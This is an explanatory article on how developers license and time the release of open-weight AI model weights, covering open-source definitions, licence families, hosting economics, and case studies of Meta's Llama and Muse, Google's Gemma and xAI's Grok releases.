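# Licence terms and release timing for publicly released AI model weights

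## Weights, licences and release dates

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets the public download its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Most of the important ones are large language models, which read and write text and computer code. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have published many of the strongest open-weight models. Meta, Google and OpenAI have also published some, though OpenAI has not released the weights of its best models. Anthropic sells access to its models but does not release their weights.

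A developer decides whether and when to release a model's weights, and under what licence. The licence sets out who may run, sell or alter the model. The developer may release the weights on the day it announces the model, weeks or months later, or never.

### What a download contains

Training starts from more or less random numbers. The computer predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After many repetitions, the developer saves the numbers, called weights, to a file. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters with which a model processes inputs and generates outputs. Anyone who has the file, enough hardware and a program that implements the model's layout can run the model.

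Model weights are harder to inspect than ordinary free software, whose source code people write and others can read. The columnist 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, points out that a weights file opens as layers of huge number tables. A user can train the model a little further on new material (fine-tuning) or store the numbers less precisely to save space (quantisation), but cannot read the file line by line to see why the model does what it does.

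The other difference is size. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which contains 896 sub-networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token (a word or word fragment). This reduces computation, since only 104 billion parameters are active at a time, but it does not reduce memory use, because the choice of experts changes from token to token and all of them must stay loaded. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors*, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even after compression.

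*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the launch notes from vLLM, a free program that runs such models, lists eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips as the easiest set-up. Kimi K3 barely fits in one eight-chip B300 machine, and on Nvidia's B200 generation it needs at least sixteen chips. These are minimums, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, which 快刀青衣 prices at about 17 million yuan, with a power draw of nearly 45 kilowatts.

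Most users therefore buy access through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. Moonshot charges 15 dollars per million output tokens for K3. 快刀青衣 estimates that a small or medium-sized firm would spend from a few thousand to tens of thousands of yuan a month this way. At 50,000 yuan a month, 17 million yuan would pay for 28 years of API use.

Renting narrows the difference but does not close it. Thunder Compute, a cloud firm that compiled public price lists in October 2026, found B300 chips on offer at 7.10 to 17.80 dollars an hour, so an eight-chip machine costs roughly 57 to 142 dollars an hour. Even at the lowest price, and ignoring the API's charge for input, the machine would have to produce about 3.8 million output tokens an hour, more than a thousand a second, before renting beat Moonshot's price. vLLM's fastest result for a single user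 was 370 tokens a second, on sixteen chips. Only someone who serves many people at once can use such a machine fully, as does a host, a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it. Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* concludes that most consumers will never experience K3's full abilities, even though its weights are free.

Meta's Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, is meant to run on a Mac or PC with a single consumer graphics chip, as Singh notes in *Knowledge Nugget*.

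Downloading the weights gives a company control over the model. An API customer depends on the seller, which can see the requests, change the model, raise the price or close the account. A company that holds the weights can adapt K3 with private data, build its own tools around it or offer a hosted version within the limits of Moonshot's licence, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. It can also keep its data on its own machines. However, it takes on the work and risk of running the model, and Moonshot cannot fix a copy on someone else's server.

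### Open-weight and open-source

Companies often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that has long approved open-source licences for software, published a stricter test in 2024, the Open Source AI Definition 1.0. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little without the materials, so the definition requires three things besides a promise:

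- the weights, under terms that the Initiative approves;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data detailed enough for "a skilled person" to "build a substantially equivalent system".

The last item, on training data, was the contested one. The developer need not hand over data it cannot lawfully share, but it must describe all the data, including where it came from and how it was selected and filtered. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, defends the compromise, arguing that much training data is not the developer's to give away. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, reports strong arguments on the other side that training data is to a model what source code is to a program, and that a test that lets developers withhold it no longer requires the essential part.

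The best-known models do not meet even the compromise definition. OSPO Alliance (2025) lists Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as failing it, and the research models Pythia and OLMo as examples of open-source AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the data that the definition requires.

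The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted four grades of openness after three months of work with the Open Source Initiative. The top two require training code and differ in whether a developer may withhold data that it cannot share. The third, "Open Weights AI", means that the weights and the code to run the model are released under an open-source licence. The fourth, "Weights Available AI", covers models whose licences restrict commercial use, territory or purpose. TechTarget observes that many people use "open-weight" more broadly, for any model they can download, whatever its licence. That broader sense is more useful for comparing licences.

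A more complete release can also have a stricter licence. Bengio and colleagues class BLOOM, a 2022 model from the BigScience research project, as one whose weights, data and code are all available but whose licence limits its use. DeepSeek released R1 without training data or training code, but under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. BLOOM is more useful to a scientist studying how a model was made, and R1 is the safer choice for a company that wants to sell a product.

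### The range of licences

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the licences that developers use into families. Four of these families cover nearly all the licences that a user of published weights will meet.

| Family | Examples | What the user may do | Conditions | Open-source licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0 | Run, alter, share and sell, also inside closed products | Keep the copyright and licence notices | Yes |
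| Responsible-AI (RAIL) | BLOOM, 2022 | Run, alter, share and sell | No use for listed purposes, such as surveillance or disinformation | No |
| Non-commercial | Creative Commons licences with the "NC" term | Run, alter and share without commercial purpose | Business use needs a separate agreement | No |
| Custom, with thresholds | Llama 3.1 Community License; the modified MIT licence of Kimi K2 | Broad use, including commercial use by most firms | Extra duties or separate permission for very large users; some add rules on naming, purpose or territory | No |

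The responsible-AI licences are now mainly of historical interest, but the argument over them continues. They were meant to give researchers wide access to a powerful model while forbidding its worst uses. Stinckwich and colleagues credit them with putting ethical commitments into a legal text, but find them insufficient on their own because the licensor has little power to enforce them on downstream users. One expert they interviewed objected that even a rule as mild as "don't break the law" forces a careful user to ask the owner which law, whereas open-source licences exist so that nobody has to ask. Another warned of a "false sense of security", since courts have yet to test these clauses.

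Custom licences also cause practical problems. Company lawyers know MIT and Apache 2.0 well, but each custom licence is new to them, and Fontana complains that the restrictions, well meant or not, are hard to interpret. A licence's name can also mislead. Kimi K2's licence is the MIT text with additional requirements for certain very large commercial deployments, so a big firm that assumes it is the standard MIT licence could miss terms that apply to it. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) warns that terms can differ even between releases of the same model, and advises companies not to treat approval of one version as approval of the next.

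Licensing has moved somewhat towards standard texts. The Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1 in May 2026, a permissive licence for models that covers patents, database rights and trade secrets as well as copyright. Nvidia, which used to write its own terms, has adopted it. Others may avoid it because a user who sues claiming that the model materials infringe a patent or copyright loses the licence.

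### The terms and the date

A licence is effective against people who can be found and who have something to lose. A clause against paid hosting will stop a large cloud company, whose lawyers read it, but will do little to stop an anonymous user abroad. Withholding the weights restricts everyone outside the company. Until the developer publishes them, outsiders can run the model only with the developer's agreement or by stealing the weights, and the developer doesn't need to sue anyone to maintain this restriction. Publication ends it, but the licence terms continue to apply for as long as someone is willing to enforce them.

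The release gap is the time between a model's announcement or first paid availability and the publication of its weights. During the gap, the developer is normally the only seller. The value of this exclusivity depends on how fast models become outdated, which happens quickly. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months, so a developer that withheld a new model's weights for four months would keep for itself the period in which customers would pay most, but the weights would have lost much of their appeal to outsiders by the time they were published.

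Developers can also delay releasing weights for safety reasons. Bengio and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer opens a model to progressively larger groups so that it can find faults before everyone has a copy. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 separates the decision to offer access through the website and API from the decision to publish the weights. If the company cannot show a sufficient margin of safety for one of its most capable models, it may postpone the weights, substitute another version or limit particular abilities, and still sell the service.

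The reason for that caution is that publication cannot be undone. A site such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can delete a file, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but this does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot force a fix onto those copies. A company that discovers a flaw in a hosted model corrects it for all customers at once, while someone with a downloaded copy may never install the new version. АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* tells Russian readers that the DeepSeek models they have already downloaded will keep working whatever the company decides about later ones.

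Similarly, a developer generally cannot withdraw a permissive licence from weights it has already released. Suppose a developer publishes a model under Apache 2.0 in March and switches in June to a licence that bans commercial use. A firm that downloaded the model in April keeps its rights, because Apache 2.0 grants them perpetually and irrevocably. The firm may also redistribute the model under Apache 2.0, so others can still get it on those terms after June. The new licence applies only to versions that the developer has not yet released. The MIT licence lacks the word "irrevocable", but it has no clause for withdrawing permission, and users generally rely on it in the same way. A custom licence can differ if its text lets the developer end or amend the grant. Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled.

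Loosening licence terms is easier than tightening them. A developer that relaxes its terms can free all existing users from the old restrictions at once. DeepSeek released its early models under a custom licence that prohibited some uses, and later moved to the MIT licence. A cautious developer therefore has reason to start with strict terms, since it can relax them later.

### When a model becomes a commodity

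When a licence lets many firms sell the same model, its developer may have little left to sell. Economists call a good a commodity when buyers do not care who supplies it. The word fits an AI model when many independent sellers offer the model in interchangeable form at prices close to cost.

The number of independent hosts includes only companies that run the weights themselves, not resellers that forward requests to the developer. It can rise very fast. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) lists Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean among the platforms that supported K3 on the day its weights came out.

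If hosts compete to sell the same service, their prices should be close together and not far above the cost of the computing. A wide spread is harder to interpret, because hosts of the same model may differ in speed, reliability or the precision at which they store the weights. Similarly, rents for the same B300 chip in Thunder Compute's list differ by a factor of two and a half. Specialist firms charge the least and Amazon the most, presumably because Amazon's customers are paying for more than the chip.

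Switching hosts is easy because many of them accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, as does a copy that a company runs itself. In the example in vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the customer's program needs little more than a web address and the model's name. But a shared format does not guarantee identical answers. The same page warns that K3 occasionally produces a request to an outside tool in a form that its own software does not expect, and advises users to check and retry. A customer will notice the switch if one host handles these errors well and the other handles them badly.

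The number of **derived models** is the number of fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise altered versions that other people publish. A large number means that outsiders are using the weights to build their own models. The count somewhat overstates this activity, since a trivial compression counts the same as months of careful training.

Two invented companies illustrate the extremes of licensing and release timing. The first, Alder, announces a 30-billion-parameter model and publishes the weights the same day under Apache 2.0. Three months later, fourteen hosts sell access to the model for 40 to 46 cents per million output tokens, against a computing cost of about 38 cents. An unhappy customer can switch hosts by changing a line in a settings file. Hugging Face lists 1,200 models derived from Alder's.

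Birch sells access to its two-trillion-parameter model for eight months before it publishes the weights. The licence then forbids paid hosting and the sharing of altered copies. Birch's model is open-weight too, but Birch remains the only seller, charging 12 dollars per million tokens that cost it 3 dollars to provide. Customers have written their software around Birch's interface and have no other host to move to.

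Had Alder waited eight months as well, it would have been the only seller for all that time, Apache licence or not.

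## Meta's Llama and Muse licences and Google's Gemma terms

In August 2026 Meta announced a 30-billion-parameter model, Muse Glimmer, and published its weights the same day under Apache 2.0, as the invented company Alder does. In October it published Muse Spark Open, a model 27 times as large, about ten weeks after launching the version that Muse Spark Open was built from. Meta released this larger model under its own licence, which limits who may sell access to it. Google had meanwhile dropped the custom terms on its small Gemma models and kept its flagship, Gemini, closed. Before these changes, both companies had spent years writing their own licences.

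### Llama's terms, 2023 to 2025

In February 2023, Meta offered the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied to use it for non-commercial work. About a week later, someone leaked the weights on the message board 4chan.

Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023 under the Llama 2 Community License, which let most companies use the model commercially for free. The main exception was that a company needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse, if on the release date its products and those of its affiliates had "greater than 700 million monthly active users in the preceding calendar month". Only a handful of companies were that big, including Google, Apple and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

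Meta counted the users once, for the month before the release. A company with 50 million users in June 2023 that later grew to 800 million kept its right to Llama 2. Meta counted again for each new version, so the same company would have needed permission for the next one. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, a web page analysing the clause, says firms above the threshold must suspend their use until Meta approves it. That is true of a firm that was above the threshold on the release date, but not of one that crossed it later.

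A second clause barred users from using Llama 2 or its output "to improve any other large language model". Developers often train a small model on text written by a larger one, a method called distillation, because the larger model's answers are cheap and fairly clean training data. The clause prohibited using Llama 2 this way to train models outside the Llama family. The Llama 3 licence, released in April 2024, kept the ban.

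Meta lifted the ban three months later with Llama 3.1. The largest version had 405 billion parameters, too many for most developers to run every day, and Meta promoted it for training smaller models. The licence required anyone who distributed a model trained on Llama's output to begin its name with "Llama".

This extended a naming duty that Meta introduced with Llama 3, when it began requiring products to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". Nvidia followed the extended rule by putting Llama at the start of the name of one derived model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron. DeepSeek called one of its own DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, which credits Llama at the end of the name instead of the start.

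The harshest term applied to the European Union. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives 25 September 2024 as Llama 3.2's release date. In the accompanying policy, Meta refused to license the multimodal models to individuals living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. They could still use the text-only models, as well as products that others had built on the multimodal ones.

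Meta published the Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. All of them were multimodal, so the EU exclusion for multimodal models now covered the whole family. A start-up in Berlin could not lawfully run Llama 4 on its own machines, though its staff could use an American company's app that ran it.

| Version | Weights published | Training other models on its output | Naming duty | Companies based in the EU |
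|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Forbidden | None beyond a copyright notice | Allowed |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | Forbidden | "Built with Meta Llama 3"; names of derived models begin with "Llama 3" | Allowed |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | Allowed | "Built with Llama"; names of derived models begin with "Llama" | Allowed |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | Allowed | As for 3.1 | Text models only |
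| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Allowed | As for 3.1 | Excluded |

Meta kept the 700-million-user rule throughout, and published the weights of each version on the day it announced it.

### Acceptable-use policies in practice

From Llama 2 onwards, Meta also attached an acceptable-use policy. It forbids using the models for crime, deception, weapons, military purposes, operating critical infrastructure such as power grids, or practising medicine or law without a licence.

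In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model to gather and process intelligence. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy, but it could do little more because the researchers already had the file. A few days later, Meta announced that it would let American government agencies and defence contractors use Llama for national-security work, which its policy forbade to everyone else. The ban on military use therefore bound organisations that were willing to ask Meta, which could exempt them, but did not stop those that used the model without asking.

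The terms also burden careful users. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for people who want to use Llama but cannot tell whether the licence or the policy permits their plans, and it begins with researchers, universities and government agencies. These users are the least likely to cause the harms on the list, but they are the ones who will delay a project while a lawyer reads the terms.

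### Muse Spark: closed in April, open in October

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. It was the company's first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang (Kahn, 2026) and the first from the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta did not publish the weights. People could use the model through Meta's app and website, and selected developers could try a private preview of the API. Meta said it "hopes to open-source future versions", which Enterprise DNA (2026) called a hedge and not a commitment.

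Meta opened a paid API with the next version, Muse Spark 1.1. According to American Companies' *Meta Launches Paid Muse Spark 1.1 API for Developers*, this was the first time Meta had charged outside developers for one of its models. It charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, roughly 75% less than OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg had argued in July 2024 that Meta could afford to give Llama away because it did not make its money by selling access to models. Once Meta had a paid API, that argument no longer held, at least for the models it charged for.

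Muse Spark 1.2 came out in early August, alongside a coding program called Muse Code. On 10 August Zuckerberg promised to open the model's weights. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) gave the timing as "in the next few weeks". The same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, which it had distilled from Muse, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta said it was "open sourcing the model weights under a permissive Apache 2.0 license", as quoted in Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version*.

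Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with these announcements. Fortune (2026) read its main claim, that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, as a jab at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sunil (2026), in *Meta to release new AI model's weights*, reports that Zuckerberg does not accept the dangers of AI as a reason for "an extreme concentration of power". On the commercial side, Zuckerberg presented American open models as the answer to Chinese ones and asked Washington to ease the rules on training data that American developers face.

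Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, more than nine weeks after promising them. The release came about ten weeks after the launch of version 1.2 and just over six months after the first Muse Spark launched in April. Meta had replaced version 1.2 with Muse Spark 1.3 six weeks earlier; the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) was writing about 1.3 on 3 September. By the time the weights came out, Meta had also launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it intends to keep closed.

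The open version also differs slightly from the model that Meta had been selling. Meta can filter requests and answers when it runs a model itself, but nobody can force people who have the weights to do so. Meta therefore gave the open version additional safety training so that it would behave safely without those filters (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). This may explain some of the delay, though Meta has not said so.

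### The $20 million clause

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". According to Riley, a company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it sells the model as a hosted service and has passed 20 million dollars in gross revenue over a 12-month period. Financial Express adds that Meta counts the revenue of affiliates too. Moonshot had already put nearly the same rule in the Kimi K3 licence in July.

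The rule depends on whether a company sells access to the model and on its total revenue. A bank with billions in revenue may run Muse Spark Open for its staff or build it into its own app without asking Meta. A start-up that hosts the model and earns 5 million dollars a year may sell access without an agreement until its revenue passes the threshold. A large cloud company needs an agreement before it sells any access, because its revenue from other products counts too.

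Llama's threshold hardly affected hosts. Specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks had far fewer than 700 million users, so they could sell access to Llama at whatever price they liked. Meta had no API business to protect at the time. The Muse licence requires these firms to get Meta's agreement, and Meta now competes with them.

Meta listed seven platforms that offered Muse Spark Open on the first day: Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI. Presumably most of them exceed the revenue threshold and have signed an agreement with Meta. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) describes Nebius as a Dutch company that receives substantial investment from Meta. Sellers that need the developer's consent are not fully independent, and the developer can charge for that consent, so the number of hosts alone would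 make Muse Spark Open look more like a commodity than it is.

The other terms resemble Llama's. Products built on the model must show the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and Meta prohibits military and critical-infrastructure uses. According to Financial Express, users may distil smaller models from it, so Meta has not brought back its old ban on training with a model's output. None of these terms apply to Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from the same family and released under Apache 2.0, so a defence contractor may use Glimmer for military work but not Muse Spark Open.

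### Google's Gemma terms

Google published its first Gemma models, small relatives of Gemini, on 21 February 2024. The Gemma Terms of Use were looser than Llama's licence in one respect, because they set no limit on a user's revenue or number of customers. But they linked to a separate Prohibited Use Policy, a web page that Google could update, so a company might spend a year building a product on Gemma and then find that a new version of the policy forbade it.

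Two other provisions made the terms awkward for distributors. They had to bind their own users to Google's restrictions, and those users had to do the same in turn. Google's definition of a derived model also included any model trained on Gemma's output to behave like Gemma, so the restrictions could apply to a model that contained none of Gemma's weights. Google also reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it believed that someone was breaking the terms. It could not practically do that to a file on a customer's disk, but a cautious lawyer would still have had to consider the clause. The software developer Simon Willison called Gemma's licence "slightly janky".

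On 2 April 2026 Google released Gemma 4, with models of up to 31 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. It said it was responding to feedback from developers, and that the licence would give them full control over their data, infrastructure and models. The new licence has no acceptable-use policy, so using Gemma 4 to commit fraud is still illegal but does not breach an agreement with Google.

Google's stated reasons are probably true, but its rivals had also left it little choice. Alibaba had released its small Qwen models under Apache 2.0 well before, and OpenAI had used the same licence in August 2025 for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years. By early 2026, developers could choose from several good small models under licences with few restrictions. Six days after Google loosened its licence, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights.

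### Why free the small model and restrict the large one

Mistral had made the same split in December 2025. Willison noted that the 123-billion-parameter version of its coding model, Devstral 2, had a clause withdrawing all rights from any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The 24-billion-parameter version came under plain Apache 2.0. Mistral's clause is stricter than Meta's in one way, because it also bars large companies from using the model in-house.

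One reason for the split is that a small model offers its developer little to sell. Muse Glimmer runs on a personal computer, so its users need no host, and a clause about hosting would bring in almost nothing. Muse Spark Open needs 700 gigabytes or more of graphics memory even when compressed, according to *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026). Meta did show it running on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes each, but most customers will rent access, so most of the income from the model will go to whoever controls the right to host it. There are also few enough hosts for Meta to find them.

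Customers' data adds to the value of being the host. According to Tunguz, Meta introduced a second price list in September, under which developers who let Meta train on their requests pay $0.10 per million input tokens instead of $1.25, a 92% discount. Meta evidently values those requests highly. When a customer sends them to another host, Meta gets neither the fee nor the data.

A small model, however, can win customers for the developer's other products. Neil Shah of the market-research firm Counterpoint, whom Sunil quotes, expects models like Glimmer to help Meta outcompete Google and Microsoft on people's own devices, because these models avoid cloud computing costs. Programmers who learn Meta's tools on a free model may later pay for a larger one.

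Meta also gives safety as a reason. According to Kitson, Wang said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This can explain why Meta withholds Muse Wonder, but not the $20 million clause, which protects income and does not stop a criminal from downloading Muse Spark Open. The parts of the release that concern safety are the extra safety training and the policy against harmful uses, and only the training affects someone who ignores the licence.

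A developer has the strongest reason to let everyone host its model when it is short of computing power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes an analyst, Chan, who argues that a Chinese laboratory with too few chips gains from open weights because other companies then run the model on theirs. Meta gains less from this because it has enormous data centres of its own.

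Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests that Meta published the large model, after closing it in April, because it saw the cost of running AI rising and companies wanting control over their models. Shah points to "insatiable demand" for open models that are not Chinese. Meta's own benchmark table supports the idea that American buyers had few alternatives. On JobBench, a test of office-type tasks that a model carries out by itself, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, against 31.1 for Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. This lead over other American models meant Meta could attach conditions that a maker of small models could not. The lead may not last, since Mistral has released a trillion-parameter model, Large 4, for the same buyers.

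These choices seem at odds with Zuckerberg's essay. If concentration of power is the danger, Meta adds to it by keeping Muse Wonder closed and by deciding which large firms may host Muse Spark Open. Kitson notes that Zuckerberg also suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta might answer that by releasing a model one step behind the best, free for most firms, it spreads power more widely than OpenAI or Anthropic do. That is a fair reply, but Zuckerberg promised much more in the essay.

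### Did Llama's terms cost it users?

On 20 April 2025, two weeks after Llama 4 came out, Willison wrote that Llama's licence was becoming "much more of a liability" because Llama now had real competition from Gemma 3, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. Willison thought the terms were just limiting enough to tip a developer towards another model when the choice was close.

Licence terms ruled out Llama for some users, regardless of the model's quality. European companies could not get a licence to Llama 4. Until July 2024, the terms also prohibited developers from using Llama's outputs to train models outside the Llama family.

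For everyone else the evidence is mixed. By the end of July 2025 Willison judged that the best open-weight models came from Chinese laboratories, and that Qwen, Moonshot and Z.ai had far surpassed Llama, Gemma and Mistral that month. Qwen released its models under Apache 2.0 and Z.ai under MIT, which fits the claim, and later that year Qwen passed Llama in total downloads on Hugging Face. But Willison was judging the models' quality, and his list included Moonshot's Kimi K2, which had a custom licence.

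Llama 4 was also a weak product. The web article *Muse Spark* repeats CNBC's description of its launch as a "disappointing debut" that "failed to captivate developers". A developer who moved to Qwen after finding Llama 4 poor would look the same in the download figures as one who moved because of the licence.

The timing also weighs against the licence as the main cause of Llama's decline. Llama was most popular in 2023 and 2024, when its terms on training other models were strictest, and it lost ground after Meta relaxed them. This is consistent with Willison's argument, because Llama had little competition in the earlier period, but not with the stronger claim that the terms alone drove users away.

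The companies' own decisions are some evidence of whether custom terms deter users, because the companies can see who declines to use their models and sometimes hear why. Google credited developers' feedback for its change to Gemma's licence. Meta chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, though it could have reused the Llama licence. Both seem to have concluded that custom terms put people off small models. For its large model, Meta either concluded the opposite or decided that the income from hosting was worth more than the lost users.

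Nobody can yet tell from market shares how much the licence of Muse Spark Open matters to developers, because the model also differs greatly from rivals such as Z.ai's GLM 5.3 in quality, price and origin. Its closest open-weight rivals are Chinese, and GLM 5.3 has a licence that Aleinikov considers practically MIT for any company with less than 10 billion dollars in revenue. Developers might prefer GLM 5.3 for that licence, or because it scores 45 on the Artificial Analysis index of model ability, against 39 for Muse Spark Open. They might prefer Muse Spark Open because it costs 0.84 dollars per task on that index, against 2.01 for GLM 5.3, or because it comes from an American company.

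Llama most likely lost some close contests because of its licence terms, and more because of Llama 4's quality. The exception is the European Union, where companies had no lawful way to run Llama 4 themselves.

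## xAI's Grok: weights published after a successor

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 six weeks after version 1.3 replaced it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also published the weights of Grok models after replacing them, but it waited much longer. Musk says xAI's approach is to sell each Grok model while it is new and release the weights once its successor is established. xAI has published Grok weights twice, in March 2024 and August 2025, but missed the date Musk gave for a third release.

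| Model | First access for paying users | Promised date for the weights | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 3 November 2023 | Week of 11 March 2024 | 17 March 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2 | 13 August 2024 | "Within months" of February 2025, later mid-August 2025 | 23 August 2025 | xAI Community License |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | About February 2026 | Still unpublished in summer 2026 | None |

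### Grok-1

Musk sued OpenAI at the end of February 2024, partly for keeping its models closed. On 11 March he said that xAI would open Grok that week, and xAI released the weights on 17 March, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI releases Grok-1 architecture, while Apple advances multimodal AI research* (2024) reported. The release gap was four and a half months.

According to the chronology in systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)* (2026), xAI published Grok-1's weights eleven days before it announced Grok-1.5 on 28 March. These dates don't support the claim in TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) that Grok-1 was an early case of xAI opening an old model after a newer one had stabilised.

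xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes the released file as the raw model from the end of pre-training in October 2023, before any training for conversation, so it was not the chatbot that subscribers to Musk's social network X were using. It was useful to people who wanted to fine-tune a model themselves and had the hardware. Willison's *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (2024) puts the requirement at about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory.

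Grok-1 was more than a year behind the best models when xAI published its weights. xAI had reported a score of 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-4 had scored 86% in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had scored 87% two weeks before xAI's release. Grok-1 was competitive among open-weight models, and *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* (Asif, Choi and colleagues, 2024) called it the largest language model yet made public. Ten days after the release, the software company Databricks published DBRX, which was less than half the size and scored slightly higher.

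### Grok 2

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it said it would open Grok 2 once the new model was stable, which it expected within months, according to Tweakers' *xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees*. Futurism noted that week that Musk was still attacking OpenAI for being closed, though every Grok since the first was also closed. In early August Musk promised to publish Grok 2's weights the following week. xAI published them on 23 August, a year and ten days after Grok 2's launch, by which time it had also launched Grok 4.

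Musk called the model Grok 2.5 and described it as "our best model last year" in a post quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. xAI calls it Grok 2 in its own repository.

Grok 2 was close to the best models when it launched in August 2024. Alpha Insights' *Thoughts on Grok 2.5* lists its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, as 56.0%, against 59.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored above 85%, partly because of a new technique in which models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Grok 2 lacked this ability, so by then it was about a year behind, three times the lag that Mozilla estimates for the best open models.

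Grok 2 was also behind other free models. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* named Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as the leaders at the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released under Apache 2.0 eighteen days earlier, scored about 80% on GPQA and ran on a single data-centre chip, while Grok 2 needed eight.

Few people have used the weights. A year after publication, xAI's *Grok 2* download page showed 7,813 downloads in the previous month and seven fine-tuned versions. None of the hosts connected to Hugging Face offered the model, though 92 people had asked for one to do so.

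The licence gave hosts another reason not to offer Grok 2. The text, dated 4 November 2025 (xAI, 2025), allows commercial use by anyone who follows the company's acceptable-use policy, so Beebom is wrong to describe it as non-commercial. But the licence is "revocable", whereas Apache 2.0 grants rights permanently, and a user who breaches it must delete every copy. It is also inconsistent about the model's output. One clause forbids using output to train other general-purpose models, but under a later one the agreement places no restrictions on any use of output. Disputes would go to a court in Tarrant County, Texas, and a firm that wanted to train on Grok 2's output could not be sure which clause the court would apply.

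### Grok 3

On the day xAI published Grok 2, Musk wrote that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months", which meant late February 2026. On 8 February 2026 someone asked on X whether xAI would open Grok 3, and Musk answered "Yes". His reply only repeated the pledge, though TechBriefly described the pledge as fulfilled.

xAI did not publish the weights in February. In May it retired Grok 3's name in the API and began sending those requests to Grok 4.3. In July systems-analysis.ru still listed Grok 3 as proprietary. 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, which summarises a Reddit discussion, says that the model was still closed a year after the promise. xAI did publish program code in the meantime, including X's recommendation algorithm in January and its coding tool Grok Build in July, which Willison (2026) examined.

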